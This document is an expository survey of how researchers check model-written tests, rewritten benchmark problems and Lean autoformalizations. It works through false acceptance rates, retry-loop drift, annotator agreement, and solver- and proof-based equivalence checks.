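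Asking another model whether the tests worked was less reliable than running them. Across four experiments, a model grader gave 92 verdicts that a test would accept the correct fix and reject a wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of these verdicts by running the test, and 31 were right. Of the 30 wrong verdicts, 14 were for tests that rejected the correct fix and 16 were for tests that accepted both patches. Even in the experiments that first discarded tests rejecting the correct fix, only 26 of 42 verdicts were right.

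These errors changed the study's result. In the experiment without that filter, the grader classified 7 of 8 weak test suites as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan's first version reported 9 of 11 repairs based on such verdicts. Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats that figure, which Rajan's later version withdraws.

Model-written tests can still be useful after this kind of check. In a larger set of training data, models had judged 324 patches to be wrong. For 290 of them, Rajan obtained a test that accepted the reference fix and rejected the patch when run. Because these repairs were checked by running the tests, they are better verified than the original labels, which came from the models' judgments.

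A test that meets both conditions may still reject other correct programs. The pylint test would accept the project's fix, which defines `get_annotation`, and reject a wrong patch that lacks that function. It would also reject a correct solution that used another name. Auditors therefore need to try at least one correct program written differently, as the SWE-Gym audit does. Rajan cites a study in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

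More tests do not necessarily give more accurate verdicts either. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, in which an extended test suite rejected some programs that the original suite had accepted. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so assuming the extended suite was always right would have roughly doubled the count of false acceptances by the original.

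The same precautions apply to programs that check mathematical constructions. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 olympiad problems that require an explicit object, such as a coloring or a graph. A language model writes a checking program for each problem. Another model-assisted step compares the program with the original problem, and the program must then accept a known correct construction. People inspect each program before it enters the benchmark.

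Running the program on a correct construction cannot show whether it also accepts incorrect ones. The inspectors could check for that fault by altering the construction to break a condition, as in the constructed tests described earlier.

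## Rewriting a task and checking it again

Researchers rewrite some benchmark tasks that have nothing wrong with them. One reason is contamination. If a question and its answer were in a model's training data, a right answer may only show that the model memorized it, so researchers change the numbers or the story. Another reason is to measure sensitivity to wording, which takes several versions of the same task because a model may solve a problem in one form and fail it in another. A third is realism, since most benchmark questions read like exam papers rather than the messages people write to chatbots. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more varied prose by having a model rewrite each task in the style of 1,200 invented people.

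A language model usually rewrites the task, and it sometimes drops or adds a condition. Researchers therefore pair it with a checker, which compares each rewrite with a trusted reference and sends failures back for another attempt.

### What is supposed to stay the same

Suppose someone asks a phone assistant to buy a pillow from a domestic brand at the lowest price, and the assistant turns this into a request for a beige memory-foam pillow at about 100 yuan. The assistant has added a color and a material, dropped the domestic brand, and replaced "the lowest price" with "about 100 yuan".

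All of these changes would count as drift in a benchmark, but some of them may be intended in an assistant. *Beyond Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MOBIMEM, a system for phone assistants that adds personal details on purpose. It stores a user's preferences and habits, looks up the ones that seem relevant to a new request, and has a language model fill them into a template for that kind of task. If this shopper always buys beige memory foam, the color and material are useful additions. The brand and the lowest price were the shopper's own conditions, so losing them is still drift.

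A checker given only the two requests can't make this distinction. If it rejects every change, it rejects the additions that make the assistant useful, but if it allows additions in general, it may miss that "about 100 yuan" contradicts the original request. It also needs the user's profile, to trace where each added detail came from, and an instruction that the rewritten request must keep every condition in the original.

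Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the lookup step with synthetic users, each with 500 past tasks and 30 deliberately vague new requests. MOBIMEM retrieved 83.1% of the relevant profile information. This score measures whether the system found the right details to add, so a rewritten request could score perfectly even if it left out the user's own conditions.

### What retries do to the accepted rewrites

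Most loops regenerate a failed rewrite until the checker accepts one or the loop reaches a limit. Retrying fills gaps in the data set, but it also raises the share of accepted rewrites that are no longer equivalent to the original task.

Suppose a model rewrites 100 tasks. On 80 of them, it preserves the meaning 95% of the time. The other 20 are harder to rephrase, and it preserves their meaning 20% of the time. The checker accepts 95% of the rewrites that preserve the meaning and 30% of those that change it.

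The first attempt produces 80 faithful rewrites (76 of easy tasks and 4 of hard ones) and 20 drifted ones. The checker accepts 76 of the faithful rewrites and 6 of the drifted ones, so 6 of the 82 accepted rewrites, or 7.3%, have drifted. The other 18 tasks go back to the rewriter. The table shows the results of allowing more attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted rewrite | Drifted rewrites among them | Share drifted |
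|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 6.0 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 93 | 8.8 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 96 | 10.4 | 10.8% |
| Until accepted | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5% |

The checker is no less accurate on later attempts. If the rewriter preserves a task's meaning with probability q, and the checker has false acceptance rate FA and false rejection rate FR, the chance that an accepted rewrite of that task has drifted is

(1 − q) × FA / [(1 − q) × FA + q × (1 − FR)].

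The formula does not include the number of attempts, so the chance that an accepted rewrite has drifted is 1.6% for an easy task and 56% for a hard one, whichever attempt succeeds. But retries increase the share of accepted rewrites that belong to hard tasks, from about 9 of 82 after one attempt to 20 of 100 by the end. More than a third of the 18 rewrites that the retries add have drifted.

Stopping after one attempt leaves out 18 tasks, 11 of which are hard to rephrase. If those 11 are also hard to solve, the rewritten benchmark is easier than the original. A better checker would make it possible to keep these tasks by retrying, while letting less drift through. If it accepted only 10% of drifted rewrites, 6.4% of the accepted rewrites would have drifted after unlimited retries.

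The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real loops only approximate. A checker that misreads one condition may reject every faithful rewrite of that task, and the loop then continues until a drifted version passes, which is a worse result than the table suggests. But if the rewriter makes the same mistake every time and the checker always catches it, the task runs out of attempts and is dropped. Some loops also give the rewriter the reason its last attempt failed. This can help it restore a missing condition, or it can steer it toward phrases that satisfy the checker.

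Recording how many attempts each rewrite took requires no extra work, and it lets people who audit a sample separately check the rewrites accepted only after several attempts, where this calculation predicts the most drift per item.

### Rewrites checked by a model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, studied whether a clearer statement helps models solve a problem. They took 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming from eight benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them in three ways:

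- *decomposition* spells out the intermediate goals
- *typed reformulation* recasts the problem as another kind of reasoning, such as planning or verification
- *concept reduction* removes incidental detail or replaces the story with symbols

A rewrite counted as legal if it was equivalent to the original, asked for the answer in the same format and did not give away any of the solution. The rewriting model never saw the answer. Every version was graded against the original answer or test suite, so if a rewrite was not equivalent, a model could solve the new problem correctly and still be marked wrong.

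The eight tested models solved 56.0% of the original problems on average, and 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if the model answered at least one version correctly. Because multiple versions give a model more chances, Zhang and colleagues ran controls with GPT-4o-mini. It solved 43.7% of the original problems in one attempt and 54.8% in at least one of six attempts. It solved 60.3% when it could try the original and five free paraphrases, and 76.0% when it could try the original and the stored rewrites from the three families.

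It is therefore important that every rewrite is legal, because one version that drops an awkward condition or hints at the method is enough for the problem to count as solved. Similarly, one false acceptance in eight attempts is enough on the StudyBench leaderboard.

The rewrites went through three stages of checking. A program looked for missing numbers, changed units and inserted answers. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with the original, and the loop regenerated failures up to a fixed limit. Finally, people inspected samples. Two annotators independently labelled 240 rewrites that had passed, 80 from each family, as legal or illegal. They agreed on 95.0% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.72).

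Neither figure is the share of illegal rewrites. Two annotators who both called half of the rewrites illegal could also agree 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not print the share, but it follows from the two figures they do print. An agreement of 95.0% leaves 12 disagreements in 240. A kappa of 0.72 requires a chance agreement p_e that satisfies

(0.95 − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.72,

so p_e is about 0.82. Chance agreement is that high if each annotator called about 10% of the rewrites illegal, or 24. The 12 disagreements account for about 6 of each annotator's 24, which leaves 18 rewrites that both called illegal. The same calculation works for each family.

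| Family | Kappa | Illegal according to both | Illegal according to one | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 1.00 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Concept reduction | 0.34 | 2 | 7 | 80 |
| Typed reformulation | 0.82 | 15 or 16 | 5 | 80 |
| All | 0.72 | 18 | 12 | 240 |

Both annotators judged 7.5% of the accepted rewrites illegal, and at least one annotator judged 12.5% illegal. Nearly all of the rewrites that both judged illegal were typed reformulations. Both annotators agreed that about a fifth of the typed reformulations had changed the task.

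Kappa alone is misleading about which family of rewrites is worse. Zhang and colleagues fairly attribute the low kappa for concept reduction to the rarity of illegal labels, but the annotators also disagreed about which rewrites were illegal. Of the nine rewrites that at least one annotator marked, both marked only two. Typed reformulation has a high kappa of 0.82 because the annotators largely agreed on which rewrites were bad.

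One of the main findings is that typed reformulation lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points on problems where a model must find something or choose among categories. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between the problem and its new frame. Some of the loss could also come from rewrites that changed the question but were still graded against the original answer key. The paper doesn't break down the illegal rewrites by type of problem, so the two causes can't be separated.

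One of the paper's examples could show either a model error or a change in the question. The original question, set in a workplace, is how a typical person would judge the cause of an event. The rewrite turns it into something like a policy evaluation and adds detail to the scenario. GPT-4o-mini answered the original correctly and the rewrite incorrectly. If the added detail bears on the cause, the second answer may be a reasonable response to a changed question.

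The labels are weaker evidence of how well GPT-4o did as a checker. Calculating its false acceptance rate requires the number of drifted rewrites it rejected, and Zhang and colleagues report neither that nor the number of retries. The sample of 240 rewrites is also small, less than 5% of the total at about five rewrites per problem.

### A second model as a check on the first

Truong and colleagues used two checkers and treated their disagreements as a measure of uncertainty. They started with 100 short descriptions of people and made 12 variations of each, which differed in age, education, native language, or gender and sexual identity. A model then rewrote tasks from three benchmarks in the style of each person. Two of the benchmarks contain questions about a passage, and the third contains data-science coding tasks.

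The researchers kept a rewritten passage if a model judged that it still entailed the stored answers. They chose models that rarely accepted a passage with the answer missing, even though these models also rejected some good passages. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B agreed on about 85% of the rewrites. The main results use Gemma's verdicts because it was stricter. The error bars show how the scores would change if the other 15% had counted.

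An overlap of 85% is hard to interpret without the acceptance rates. If each model accepted 90% of the rewrites, they would agree on 82% by chance. The error bars also can't account for a rewrite that drifted from the original task but was accepted by both models. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, and the risk of shared mistakes is greater here because the same two models wrote the rewrites.

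Adding disputed rewrites lowered the scores about 88% of the time, and Truong and colleagues conclude that their reported losses are conservative. The result suggests that the filter removes rewrites that would lower scores because they are missing information. But it is little help in estimating how many such rewrites remain among those that both models passed.

Even a small remainder could matter. On CosmosQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Qwen3 32B was right 78% of the time on the styles that models handled best and 73% on those they handled worst. If a passage no longer contains the answer, a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If an extra 9% of the passages in the worst-handled styles had lost the answer, that would account for the whole five-point gap (0.09 × (78 − 25) is about 5).

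That is a real possibility because drift may depend on style. Nine of the 14 styles that did badly across all three benchmarks belonged to people described as having less than a high-school education. A model that imitates such a person may write simpler sentences and leave out details. The researchers had the passages rewritten in standard American English as a baseline, but this only measures the damage rewriting does in general, not how much more a particular style does.

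Entailment is also a weaker requirement than equivalence. Suppose a passage says that Anna bought three red apples and two green ones, and the question is how many red apples she bought. A rewrite that leaves out the green apples still entails the answer "three", but it removes the detail most likely to mislead a model. The check would accept this rewrite even though the task has become easier.

### Rewrites checked by a solver

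A program can make the final decision if the task has a formal version. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) generates counting problems in Cofola, a formal language with its own solver. The solver calculates the exact answer, and fixed templates turn the formal problem into English. The resulting English is stilted. In one example, the ten elements of a set are listed as e₁, e₂ and so on, and the question is how many ways there are to select seven of them.

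To find out whether the stilted wording held models back, the researchers rewrote the problems in three steps.

1. Gemini 3 Flash turned each problem into a more natural story, with the formal version in its prompt. The example above became a question about choosing 7 students for a debate team from a group of 10.
2. The same model translated the story back into Cofola.
3. The solver counted the solutions of the new formal problem. If the count equalled the original answer, the rewrite was accepted, and otherwise the loop tried again up to a limit.

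The loop accepted 661 rewrites. Equal counts do not prove that a rewrite encodes exactly the same counting problem as the original, though Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues write that the procedure guarantees this for every one. There are 10 ways to choose two people out of five and also 10 ways to choose three, so a story that changed the size of the committee from two to three would pass. The same could happen with the debate team, since choosing 7 of 10 students and choosing 3 of 10 both give 120.

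The evaluator could expose the drift by running the solver again on both formal versions with six people instead of five, which would give counts of 15 and 20. Comparing the two formal programs directly, while allowing for renamed objects, would also expose it and would catch differences that don't affect the count.

A rewrite that changes a condition is unlikely to have the same answer by coincidence if the original count is large, such as 331,776 in one of the published examples. Coincidences are more likely when the count is small or the choices are symmetrical. On most of these problems, a solver check therefore has a much lower false acceptance rate than a typical model grader, so retries do less harm.

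The other weakness is that the solver cannot check the translation back into Cofola. If the story is ambiguous, the model that wrote it may well translate it according to the intended meaning, and the count will then match even though a reader could understand the story differently.

Such ambiguity does occur with these problems. Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues analyzed GPT-5.5's mistakes and found that it sometimes misread the condition that a group is not together. In Cofola, this condition means that the members don't all form one block, but GPT-5.5 took it to mean that no two members are next to each other. For three friends among five people in a row, the first reading gives 84 arrangements and the second gives 12. Both are defensible readings of "the three friends do not sit together", and a loop in which one model writes and translates can't be used to determine which one another reader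 will choose.

If the changed problem happens to have the same count as the original, this does little harm to scoring, because the stored answer is still right, provided the translation is correct. It matters more for the comparison the researchers wanted to make, because the changed problem can be easier or harder than the original.

Four models were tested on 300 of the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 80.4% of the template versions and 79.6% of the stories, but it solved both versions in only 72.5% of the pairs. It solved about 8% of the pairs only as a template and about 7% only as a story, and these differences nearly cancel out in the overall scores. GPT-5.5 was more consistent, solving 92.6% of the template versions, 94.6% of the stories, and both versions in 91.8% of the pairs. Some of the cases where a model solved only one version may be due to ordinary variation between runs, which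 running the same wording twice would have measured.

### New problems with a proved answer

*RePro*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, departs further from the original problems. It changes the numbers and story of school-mathematics problems to prevent models from relying on memory. Each changed problem needs a new answer, which *RePro* accepts only with a proof that Lean has checked.

The language model Qwen3-Max rewrites a problem and screens the result for missing or contradictory conditions. A second model translates the rewrite into a Lean statement, which must compile. Qwen3-Max then judges whether the Lean statement matches the rewritten text. A theorem-proving model gets up to three attempts at a proof. If Lean accepts one, a language model copies the final answer from the proof but may not calculate anything, and a further check confirms that this answer is the quantity the problem asks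 for.

The two kinds of retry in this pipeline carry different risks. Repeating the proof search is safe, because Lean rejects an invalid proof however often the prover tries. The second and third attempts raised the share of GSM8K problems with a usable rewrite from 76.2% to 88.3%, and of MATH problems from 50.2% to 59.2%. Regenerating a rewrite or its Lean statement until Qwen3-Max approves it is riskier, because each retry adds another chance of a mistaken approval, as in the retry calculation.

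Hard problems are less likely than easy ones to yield a usable rewrite. On MATH, the share of problems with one fell from 92.2% at the lowest difficulty level to 33.7% at the highest. In a trial with 30 problems from AIME 2025, a harder competition, no usable rewrites remained. A benchmark built this way under-represents the problems that best distinguish strong models, unless its makers sample more of them, as Zhou, Li and colleagues did to get about 200 at each level.

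Zhou, Li and colleagues report that all of RePro's retained problems are well defined, feasible and paired with a correct answer. For three earlier rewriting methods, 87% to 95% of answers were correct on GSM8K and 80% to 87% on MATH. Those methods keep problems whose new answers nobody has proved, which is a real weakness. However, RePro's 100% for correctness is partly due to how the paper defines it, because an answer counts as correct if it has a verified proof and matches the requested quantity, and the pipeline discards every problem that fails this test. A similar combination of automatic checks, with human help in ambiguous cases, determines whether problems are well defined and feasible.

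An independent human audit provides better evidence. Auditors saw the original problem, the rewrite and the answer, but not the proofs or automatic verdicts. They checked 600 rewrites from each of the four methods and found no faults in RePro's. The 3/n rule would put RePro's error rate below about 0.5%.

The audit's perfect agreement is a little suspicious, though. The auditors agreed with the automatic verdicts on all three criteria for all 2,400 rewrites, and some of those 7,200 judgements were about whether a problem is ambiguous. By comparison, the two annotators in *Same Task, Different Statement* disagreed on one rewrite in twenty.

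One of the published examples also contradicts the 100% figure. In the original problem, Annie and Barbara agree to meet at the midpoint between their locations, but Barbara has misread her map. The question is how far apart the planned and correct meeting points are in the x-direction. In the rewrite, Annie is at (−2, 7) and Carlos first reports (4, −1), then corrects this to (6, −5). The agreement to meet at the midpoint is replaced with "Based on this, they decide on a meeting point." The stored answer, 1, is right if they meet halfway, because the midpoints have x-coordinates of 1 and 2. But the text doesn't require them to meet there, so the problem is not well defined by the paper's own definition.

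Zhou, Li and colleagues include this case for a different reason, as an example of clearer phrasing helping models answer correctly. The models presumably guessed that the meeting point was the midpoint. The auditors may have assumed the same in such cases, especially since they could see the original problem.

RePro could look better because it keeps easier problems, so the researchers also compared all the methods on problems that RePro had handled successfully. On MATH, the error rates of two earlier methods fell from 20% and 19% to 13% and 12%, so easier problems account for about a third of their errors. On GSM8K, the error rates of the same two methods rose from 13% and 11% to 19%. If the second set were an 88% subset of the same rewrites, its errors alone would be about 17% of the full set, which is more than the 13% and 11% reported. The two sets of GSM8K figures must therefore come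 from different rewrites or different problems.

RePro's proof guarantees the answer to the Lean statement, but RePro relies on Qwen3-Max to check that the statement matches the English text. Qwen3-Max has to judge them consistent in three separate calls. If a single call accepted 30% of mismatches and the three calls erred independently, only 2.7% of mismatches would pass all three. But the calls use the same model and prompt with randomness turned off, so they will mostly return the same verdict, and the rate could stay close to 30%. Qwen3-Max also wrote the text it is judging, so it may assume a condition that the text leaves out.

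The midpoint problem fits this pattern. A Lean statement that leads to the answer 1 must use the midpoint in some form. The checker's instructions are to reject any statement with a condition that isn't in the English text, yet this one evidently passed. Zhou, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the screen doesn't prove that text and formula agree. The next section covers how often such translations fail when people inspect them.

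### A valid new task or the same task

A rewritten problem can be valid without being equivalent to the original. A *valid new task* only has to be clear and solvable, with the right stored answer, and RePro is designed to produce tasks of this kind. Its rewriting prompt includes an instruction to keep the same structure and difficulty, but its checker compares the rewrite with the Lean statement, not with the original.

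One of RePro's examples asks for the cost per page of two 50-page notebooks bought for $5 in total. The rewrite has four 80-sheet sketchbooks bought for $16 in total. The tasks are different and both are valid, but both answers are 5 cents, so a model that had memorized the original answer would also get the rewrite right. If the purpose of rewriting is to prevent a model from relying on memorized answers, comparing the new answer with the old one would catch such cases.

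The four studies of rewritten benchmarks differ in what they tried to preserve and in what they tested.

| Study | Intended to stay the same | What the automatic check tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Meaning, conditions, goal and correct answers | Whether GPT-4o found a difference between rewrite and original |
| Truong and colleagues | All information in the task | Whether the rewritten passage still entailed the stored answers |
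| Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues | The formal counting problem | Whether the back-translated problem had the same count |
| Zhou, Li and colleagues | Structure, difficulty and type of answer | Whether the new answer had a proof and the Lean statement seemed to match the rewrite |

Only Zhang and colleagues had their checker compare the whole rewrite with the whole original, and only their human labels give direct evidence about whether the two are equivalent. Those labels also show the most drift, probably because only their labelers looked for it.

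The standard a study needs depends on its conclusion. A fresh test set only needs valid tasks. A claim that models are sensitive to wording requires equivalent tasks, because a model may do worse on a changed task for reasons unrelated to wording. A claim about memorization falls in between. Zhou, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2-1.5B lost 21 points on the easiest MATH problems after rewriting, which could mean that it had memorized the originals or that the new versions were harder. Models tended to lose slightly more on rewrites with longer solutions, though the correlation was only 0.17, and some models improved. The researchers therefore treat the losses as a possible sign of memorization, not as proof.

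None of these loops has a published false acceptance rate for drifted rewrites, and the retry calculation depends most on that rate. An evaluator can estimate it with constructed tests like those described earlier, altering rewrites that people have confirmed as faithful and counting how many altered versions the checker accepts. If a loop compares answers, some of the alterations should leave the answer unchanged.

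## Translating a task into a formal statement

RePro and CombEval both rely on a language model to translate an English problem into a formal one, a step known as autoformalization. This step divides the work between the two kinds of check more sharply than answer grading does. Lean's compiler decides exactly whether a statement is well formed, meaning that every symbol in it exists and every expression has a suitable type. A reader, either a person or a model, must judge whether the statement makes the same claim as the English text. The obvious design is to require both to accept, but only the reader can reject a mistranslation that compiles, so false acceptances depend entirely on the reader.

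Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, describe a problem that asks how many children share 12 candies if each child gets 4. The Lean translation requires only that the answer divide 12, which drops the condition that each child gets 4. The translation compiles, and Lean accepts a proof for the right answer, 3, because 12 = 3 × 4. It also accepts a proof for the wrong answer, 6, because 12 = 6 × 2.

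Lin and colleagues use a deterministic test to detect wrong translations. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers under the same statement, the translation must be wrong. On 626 problems from MATH-500 and two competitions, the test flagged 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the translations. It flagged at least 6.1% of the statements written by three open-weight translation models. Both figures are lower bounds on the error rate, because the test only catches translations that are too loose, and only when the prover finds a second answer. A translation passes if it adds an extra condition or states a different problem that has a single answer.

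Dropped conditions can be much harder to see. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) includes a textbook exercise to prove that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The English text assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. The Lean version has the same conditions almost word for word but loses that assumption, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, gives every matrix an "inverse" and sets it to zero when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition, since zero times zero is zero and the "inverse" of zero is zero. That set does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Two model graders gave this translation 6 and 10 points out of 10, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

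### Two graders behind a compiler

Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied rewritten problems) collected 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The statements have no reference translations. They accept a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations across all the systems, and Gemini, the second grader, accepted 1,309 of those, so the gate's verdict is nearly always the same as GPT-5.2's.

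The table covers eight systems. Herald, StepFun-Formalizer and Kimina-Autoformalizer are models trained to translate, while Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover are trained to write proofs. The agent is GPT-5.2 with tools, including access to Lean's error messages. Kimina's two models and StepFun-Formalizer translated 217 of the 227 statements, and the other five systems translated all of them.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Share of compiling translations rejected |
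|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20% | 14% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87% | 58% | 34% |
| Herald | 22% | 10% | 53% |
| Kimina-Prover | 11% | 5% | 58% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 34% | 12% | 63% |
| Goedel-Prover | 21% | 6% | 70% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first two columns, which is largest for the agent, at 29.5 percentage points. The agent's gap is larger partly because far more of its translations compiled. Of the translations that compiled, the graders rejected a third of the agent's and more than half of those from four other systems. Gemini and GPT-5.2 had the two lowest rejection rates, but they were also the graders and may have missed their own mistakes.

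One human expert reviewed a random sample of 70 of the agent's translations that the graders had accepted, and confirmed 67. Three reviewers who did not know the graders' verdicts judged all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but that the graders had rejected. A majority judged 54 of them unfaithful, as the graders had, and the other 13 faithful.

If 3 in 70 of the agent's 131 accepted translations are unfaithful, the gate accepts about 9% of unfaithful translations and rejects about 9% of faithful ones. On that assumption, the graders accepted about 6 unfaithful translations and rejected 54, and they accepted about 125 faithful translations and rejected 13. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gate rarely accepts an unfaithful translation but rejects some faithful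 ones. Their conclusion describes the share of each verdict that was wrong, 4% of acceptances and 19% of rejections, rather than the share of unfaithful or faithful translations that the graders misjudged.

The third audit used an outside system, Harmonic's Aristotle. The gate agreed with the majority of the same three reviewers on 54 of 59 translations, or 91.5%. The compiler alone would have done almost as well. Of the 59 translations, 53 compiled, and the reviewers judged 47 of those faithful. Accepting everything that compiled and rejecting the other six would therefore have matched the reviewers' majority on 53 of 59. The graders caught four of the six unfaithful translations that compiled, but they also rejected three faithful ones.

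LeanScorer, a grading method by Yu and colleagues that combines partial scores from a language model, agreed with the reviewers on 45 of the same 59 translations. It caught three of the six unfaithful translations but rejected 11 faithful ones. The difference between the two methods is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). However, LeanScorer ran on DeepSeek-V3, an older model than GPT-5.2, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the scoring method and how much from the model.

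The human labels are uncertain. Pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, with a kappa between 0.12 and 0.27. Two of the three reviewers co-wrote the paper. Later checks in Lean showed that a majority of the reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

### What compiler feedback adds

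The agent could get a draft from Herald, search for definitions in Mathlib and on the web, and run its statement in Lean to read the error messages. Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with all eight combinations of these three tools on the 227 statements.

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Draft | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 29 |
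| Draft and search | 121 | 84 | 37 |
| Feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Feedback and draft | 207 | 122 | 85 |
| Feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Averaged over the other tools, feedback from Lean raised the compilation rate by 49.3 percentage points but the acceptance rate by only 27.2. The other 22.1 points, nearly half of the compilation gain, came from statements that compiled but failed the meaning check.

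The model rarely spoiled a good translation while fixing errors. With feedback as its only tool, 90 statements became accepted and 8 lost their acceptance. At least 59 of the 76 rejected statements had not compiled without feedback. With feedback, these statements compiled but still had errors that can only be found by reading them.

The loop's stopping rule contributes to this, because a run ends as soon as the statement compiles in Lean. The prompt also includes an instruction to check the meaning, but the program doesn't enforce it. As in the rewriting loops, the agent keeps trying until a check passes, and this check accepts any well-formed statement, whatever it means.

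Translations from long runs are the most suspect. With feedback available, the graders accepted 83% of translations from runs of one or two steps but only 11% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. The extra steps may not cause the drop, since long runs also involve harder statements and some never compile.

Search helped the agent avoid some of these failures. Adding it to feedback reduced the number of statements that compiled but were rejected from 76 to 57. When the agent also had drafts, the number fell from 85 to 67. The number of accepted statements rose only slightly. Adding search to feedback alone made 30 statements acceptable but 25 others unacceptable.

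Drafts from Herald raised the acceptance rate by one point, which could be chance.

### Graders overtaken by the systems they grade

Zhang and colleagues also tested two models released after GPT-5.2. When the models had no tools, 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's statements compiled, as did 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.2, now the only grader, accepted 83.3% of the statements from each. It had accepted 20.7% of its own translations made without tools. Both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training, since they are public.

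GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling translations. To find out why, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 examine each one with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol check the result. This review attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors. It attributed 32 to grader errors, 11 to a defective textbook statement, and 7 to both the grader and the statement.

The researchers first tried the review on 69 rejected translations that people had labelled. It found 47 of the 57 that the human majority considered unfaithful, and cleared 8 of the 12 considered faithful. Those translations came from older systems, though, and graders tend to miss more of a stronger author's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 was also reviewing its own translations. But the conclusion would hold even if the review had missed most of the real errors. If it had found only one in four, only about 16 of the 54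 rejected translations would contain real errors.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 accepted a translation from one new model and rejected an essentially identical one from the other. Lean confirmed the equivalence in nine of them. One pair had identical text, but GPT-5.2 gave one copy 10 points and the other 2. In another case, GPT-5.2 objected that a product of two permutations was the inverse of the intended one, but a calculation in Lean showed that it was not.

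The grader need not have become less accurate for this to happen. If e is the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, the share of rejections that are real errors is

e × (1 − FA) / [e × (1 − FA) + (1 − e) × FR].

Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% are correct. A false rejection rate that hardly mattered for the older systems therefore accounts for most of the newer models' apparent failures. If the error rates are the same for every system, the grader can still rank them, but it can no longer show how close the best ones are to perfect.

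After five more verdicts on each translation, GPT-5.2 still rejected 37 of the 50 that the review had not classified as translation errors. When it regraded 16 rejected translations that people considered faithful, it accepted the same 8 with or without the relevant Mathlib definitions in the prompt.

When a source statement is defective, a translator can keep the mistake or repair it, and no grader can determine from the text alone which is right. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent about which it accepted. In three cases, it rejected Claude Opus 5.5's repair and gave GPT-6 Astra's literal version 10 points, and in a fourth it did the reverse. The researchers flagged 18 of the 227 statements as false as written or missing context, so anyone grading such translations needs a rule for these cases.

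A newer grader might reduce the false rejections, but the newest models still miss changes of meaning. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), experts marked every mismatch in 460 translations, of which 296 were unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra scored best of eight models at finding the mismatches, but it found all of them in only 34.3% of the unfaithful translations. This task is harder than giving a single verdict, because the model had to identify the words and code that disagreed.

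Many mismatches also depend on material elsewhere in a book. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a textbook says early on that its theorems cover both real and complex numbers, but a translation of a later theorem covers only the complex case. The researchers withheld such background for 85 translations that nobody could judge without it. The best model classified only 28.2% of them as impossible to decide.

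### Proofs in both directions

If someone has already written a trusted translation, a program can compare a new one with it. The best-known method is BEq, short for bidirectional extended definitional equivalence, which Qi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, use a strict version:

1. Lean assumes the first statement without proof.
2. A search command looks for a proof of the second statement, which must use the first.
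3. The program swaps the two statements and repeats the search.

The two count as equivalent if both searches succeed. Wu and colleagues use the method to select training data, reward their model during training and score it. Their larger model scored 40.5% on the benchmark FormalMATH-Lite.

A failed search doesn't show that two statements differ, because the search may have run out of time or the proof may need a step that the program never tries. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues ran a less strict version of BEq on 183 pairs of accepted translations, where an expert had confirmed one translation in each pair. The check found proofs in both directions for 113 pairs, or 62%. The graders' acceptances were right about 96% of the time, so most of the other 70 pairs are probably equivalent too. The 59.5% of problems on which StepFun-Formalizer failed may also include correct translations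 for which the search found no proof.

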